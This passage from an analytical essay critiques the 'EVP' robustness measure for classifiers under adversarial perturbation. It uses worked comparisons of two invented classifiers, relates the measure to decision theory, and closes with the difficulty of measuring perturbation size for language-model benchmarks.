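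For systems that may face occasional attacks, the choice depends on how common and how harmful the attacks are. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. S is wrong on 5% of unaltered inputs and R on 20%, but under attack at a budget of 0.25, S is wrong on 52.5% and R on 30%. If all errors are equally harmful, R does less expected harm only when attackers target more than 40% of inputs. That threshold falls to about 6% if an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, and to about 0.7% if it is a hundred times as harmful.

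McCoppin and colleagues suggest that a limit on perturbation size might be useful alongside the viability threshold. The limit would exclude changes large enough for people to notice, because these may alter the meaning of the picture. But an evaluator who adopts such a limit must again choose a maximum size, which EVP was meant to avoid.

### What a classifier is worth at the threshold

The viability threshold also reflects what performance is worth to the user. If the threshold τ is the user's break-even point, as in the mail-sorting example, the user's gain is proportional to a − τ, but EVP counts all of a.

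If a user saves 30 cents on every input the classifier handles and loses a dollar on every error, the average gain per input at accuracy a is a − 0.70 dollars, so the user breaks even at 70% accuracy. The following comparison, which McCoppin and colleagues don't make, applies this arithmetic to the invented classifiers S and R and assumes that every perturbation size from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely. Because the classifiers are invented, it shows that the choice of rule can change the ranking, but not how often this happens with real classifiers.

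| What counts | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, where it is at least 70% (EVP's rule) | 0.217 | 0.375 |
| Accuracy minus 70%, with the classifier switched off below 70% | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy minus 70% at every size | −0.225 | 0 |

R does much better than S under EVP's rule, but S does better under the break-even rule. There, S earns about $33 per thousand inputs compared with R's $25, because R never gets more than ten points above 70%.

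The two rules agree more often if users stop using the classifier before they start losing money. Many would want a safety margin, so τ may be higher than the true break-even point b. The classifier's value is then a − b while accuracy a is at least τ, and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.70 and b = 0.65, S is worth 0.046 and R 0.050, so R is ahead again. The order changes at b = 0.667, so a margin of just over three points is enough to restore EVP's ranking in this example, although EVP still greatly overstates the difference.

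EVP's rule is exactly right when b is zero. This could happen if wrong answers did no harm but a contract or regulator prohibited use below 70%. The user would then lose all the value of the correct answers at the threshold, so functionality really would drop suddenly. A user who instead bases τ on costs and benefits, as McCoppin and colleagues recommend, has a reason not to use their formula for functionality.

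### Failures that nobody notices

Both EVP's rule and the break-even rule assign a value of zero below the threshold. This assumes the user knows when accuracy is too low and stops using the classifier. But McCoppin and colleagues observe in their introduction that people notice adversarial attacks only after the classifier's performance has suffered. A user can't measure a classifier's current accuracy without checking its answers, and the perturbations may be too small to see.

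If the user never notices, S loses an average of 22.5 cents per input and R breaks even, as the last row of the table shows. S now does much worse because its accuracy falls to zero by a size of 0.5, whereas R's falls only to 60%.

Most users would fall somewhere between noticing at once and never noticing. Let q be the share of inputs with below-threshold accuracy that the classifier handles before the user switches it off. The average values are then

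S: 0.033 − 0.258q
R: 0.025 − 0.025q

R is the better choice when q exceeds about 3.4%. If each damaging attack affects 1,000 inputs and the user notices only after 50 of them, q is 5%, and R is worth 0.024 compared with S's 0.020. S's net value is negative if q is above about 13%. For this user, detecting failures quickly matters as much as the choice of classifier.

EVP also ranks R first, but it is the same whether or not users notice failures. Once losses below the threshold count, an evaluator also needs the maximum perturbation size M, which EVP omits, because a larger M adds losses that differ between classifiers. For example, if nobody ever notices a failure and perturbation sizes are spread evenly from 0 to M, S and R tie at an average accuracy of 76% when M is 0.2. S is better for a smaller M and R for a larger one.

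McCoppin and colleagues leave "soft" thresholds to future work. These could remove the sudden drop at τ, but a soft threshold that rises from zero at τ, as the break-even rule does, would still score every lower accuracy as zero. Functionality has to become negative to account for unnoticed failures.

### Whether robustness needs its own measure

In engineering design, Malak, Baxter and Hsiao (2015) made a more general criticism in *A Decision-based Perspective on Assessing System Robustness*. They found existing measures of robustness inconsistent with the accepted theory of rational choice. Many of these measures used the standard deviation of a system's responses, or the expected ratio of its performance under perturbation to its normal performance.

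Measures of how much accuracy changes under perturbation can mislead. At a perturbation size of 0.25, R's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a ratio of 0.875. A classifier that is 40% accurate with or without perturbations has a ratio of 1 and a standard deviation of zero, so it looks more robust on both measures, even though R is far more accurate in both conditions. EVP avoids this problem because a classifier that is at least as accurate as another at every perturbation size can't have a lower EVP.

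Malak and colleagues conclude that designers should state what they ultimately want, such as profit or patients' health, and maximise its expected utility, and that they don't need a separate measure of robustness. Someone who dislikes risk can use a concave utility function, in which each further gain adds less utility than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of daily profit in dollars, a system that earns $50 every day has an expected utility of 7.07. A system that earns $100 on half of all days and nothing on the rest has the same average profit but an expected utility of 5, so a designer maximising expected utility would choose the steadier system.

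McCoppin and colleagues' functionality is not concave, so it can reward risk. At τ = 0.70, a classifier that is always 69% accurate has a functionality of zero, while one that is 70% accurate half the time and 0% accurate the other half has an expected functionality of 0.35. Few people would want the second classifier unless they could switch it off in time or had no use for 69% accuracy.

However, expected utility requires the user to supply both a utility function and probabilities. Simpler methods restrict the preferences that designers can express, and *A Review of Methods for Design Under Uncertainty* (2010) notes that such restrictions can be valuable to them. A minimum accuracy is one such restriction. A hospital may find it much easier to agree on a minimum of 80% than on the value of every possible accuracy.

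Other theorists reject maximising expected utility when nobody can give meaningful probabilities. An abstract quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) argues that doing so may be self-deceptive. It recommends robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that stays good enough under the greatest uncertainty. For classifiers, that is the one with the largest viable range D_τ. EVP takes its threshold from robust satisficing and its weights from expected utility. Someone who can't assign probabilities to perturbation sizes has little reason to add them to D_τ. If they can assign them, they could also replace accuracy with its actual value.

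### Perturbation size for text

Language models pose a more basic problem for these measures because there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to a text. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, notes that methods developed for images are hard to transfer because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Counting changed letters doesn't work because adding two letters can turn a question about floods in Austria into one about floods in Australia, which has a different answer, while a paraphrase can change almost every word without changing the answer. *SCORE* (2026) checks that answers stay the same when a question is reworded and change when it names a different place or hazard. Other tests sort perturbations by kind instead of size. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on questions rewritten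 with synonyms or different sentence structures. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports the largest drop in performance within each group of perturbations and the gap between the group's best and worst results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had drops comparable to those of open-weight models when the test changed individual words or added context, but it was relatively robust to padding around the prompt. A user could set a minimum accuracy for each group, but couldn't measure a viable range or calculate an area without a way to order the perturbations from small to large.
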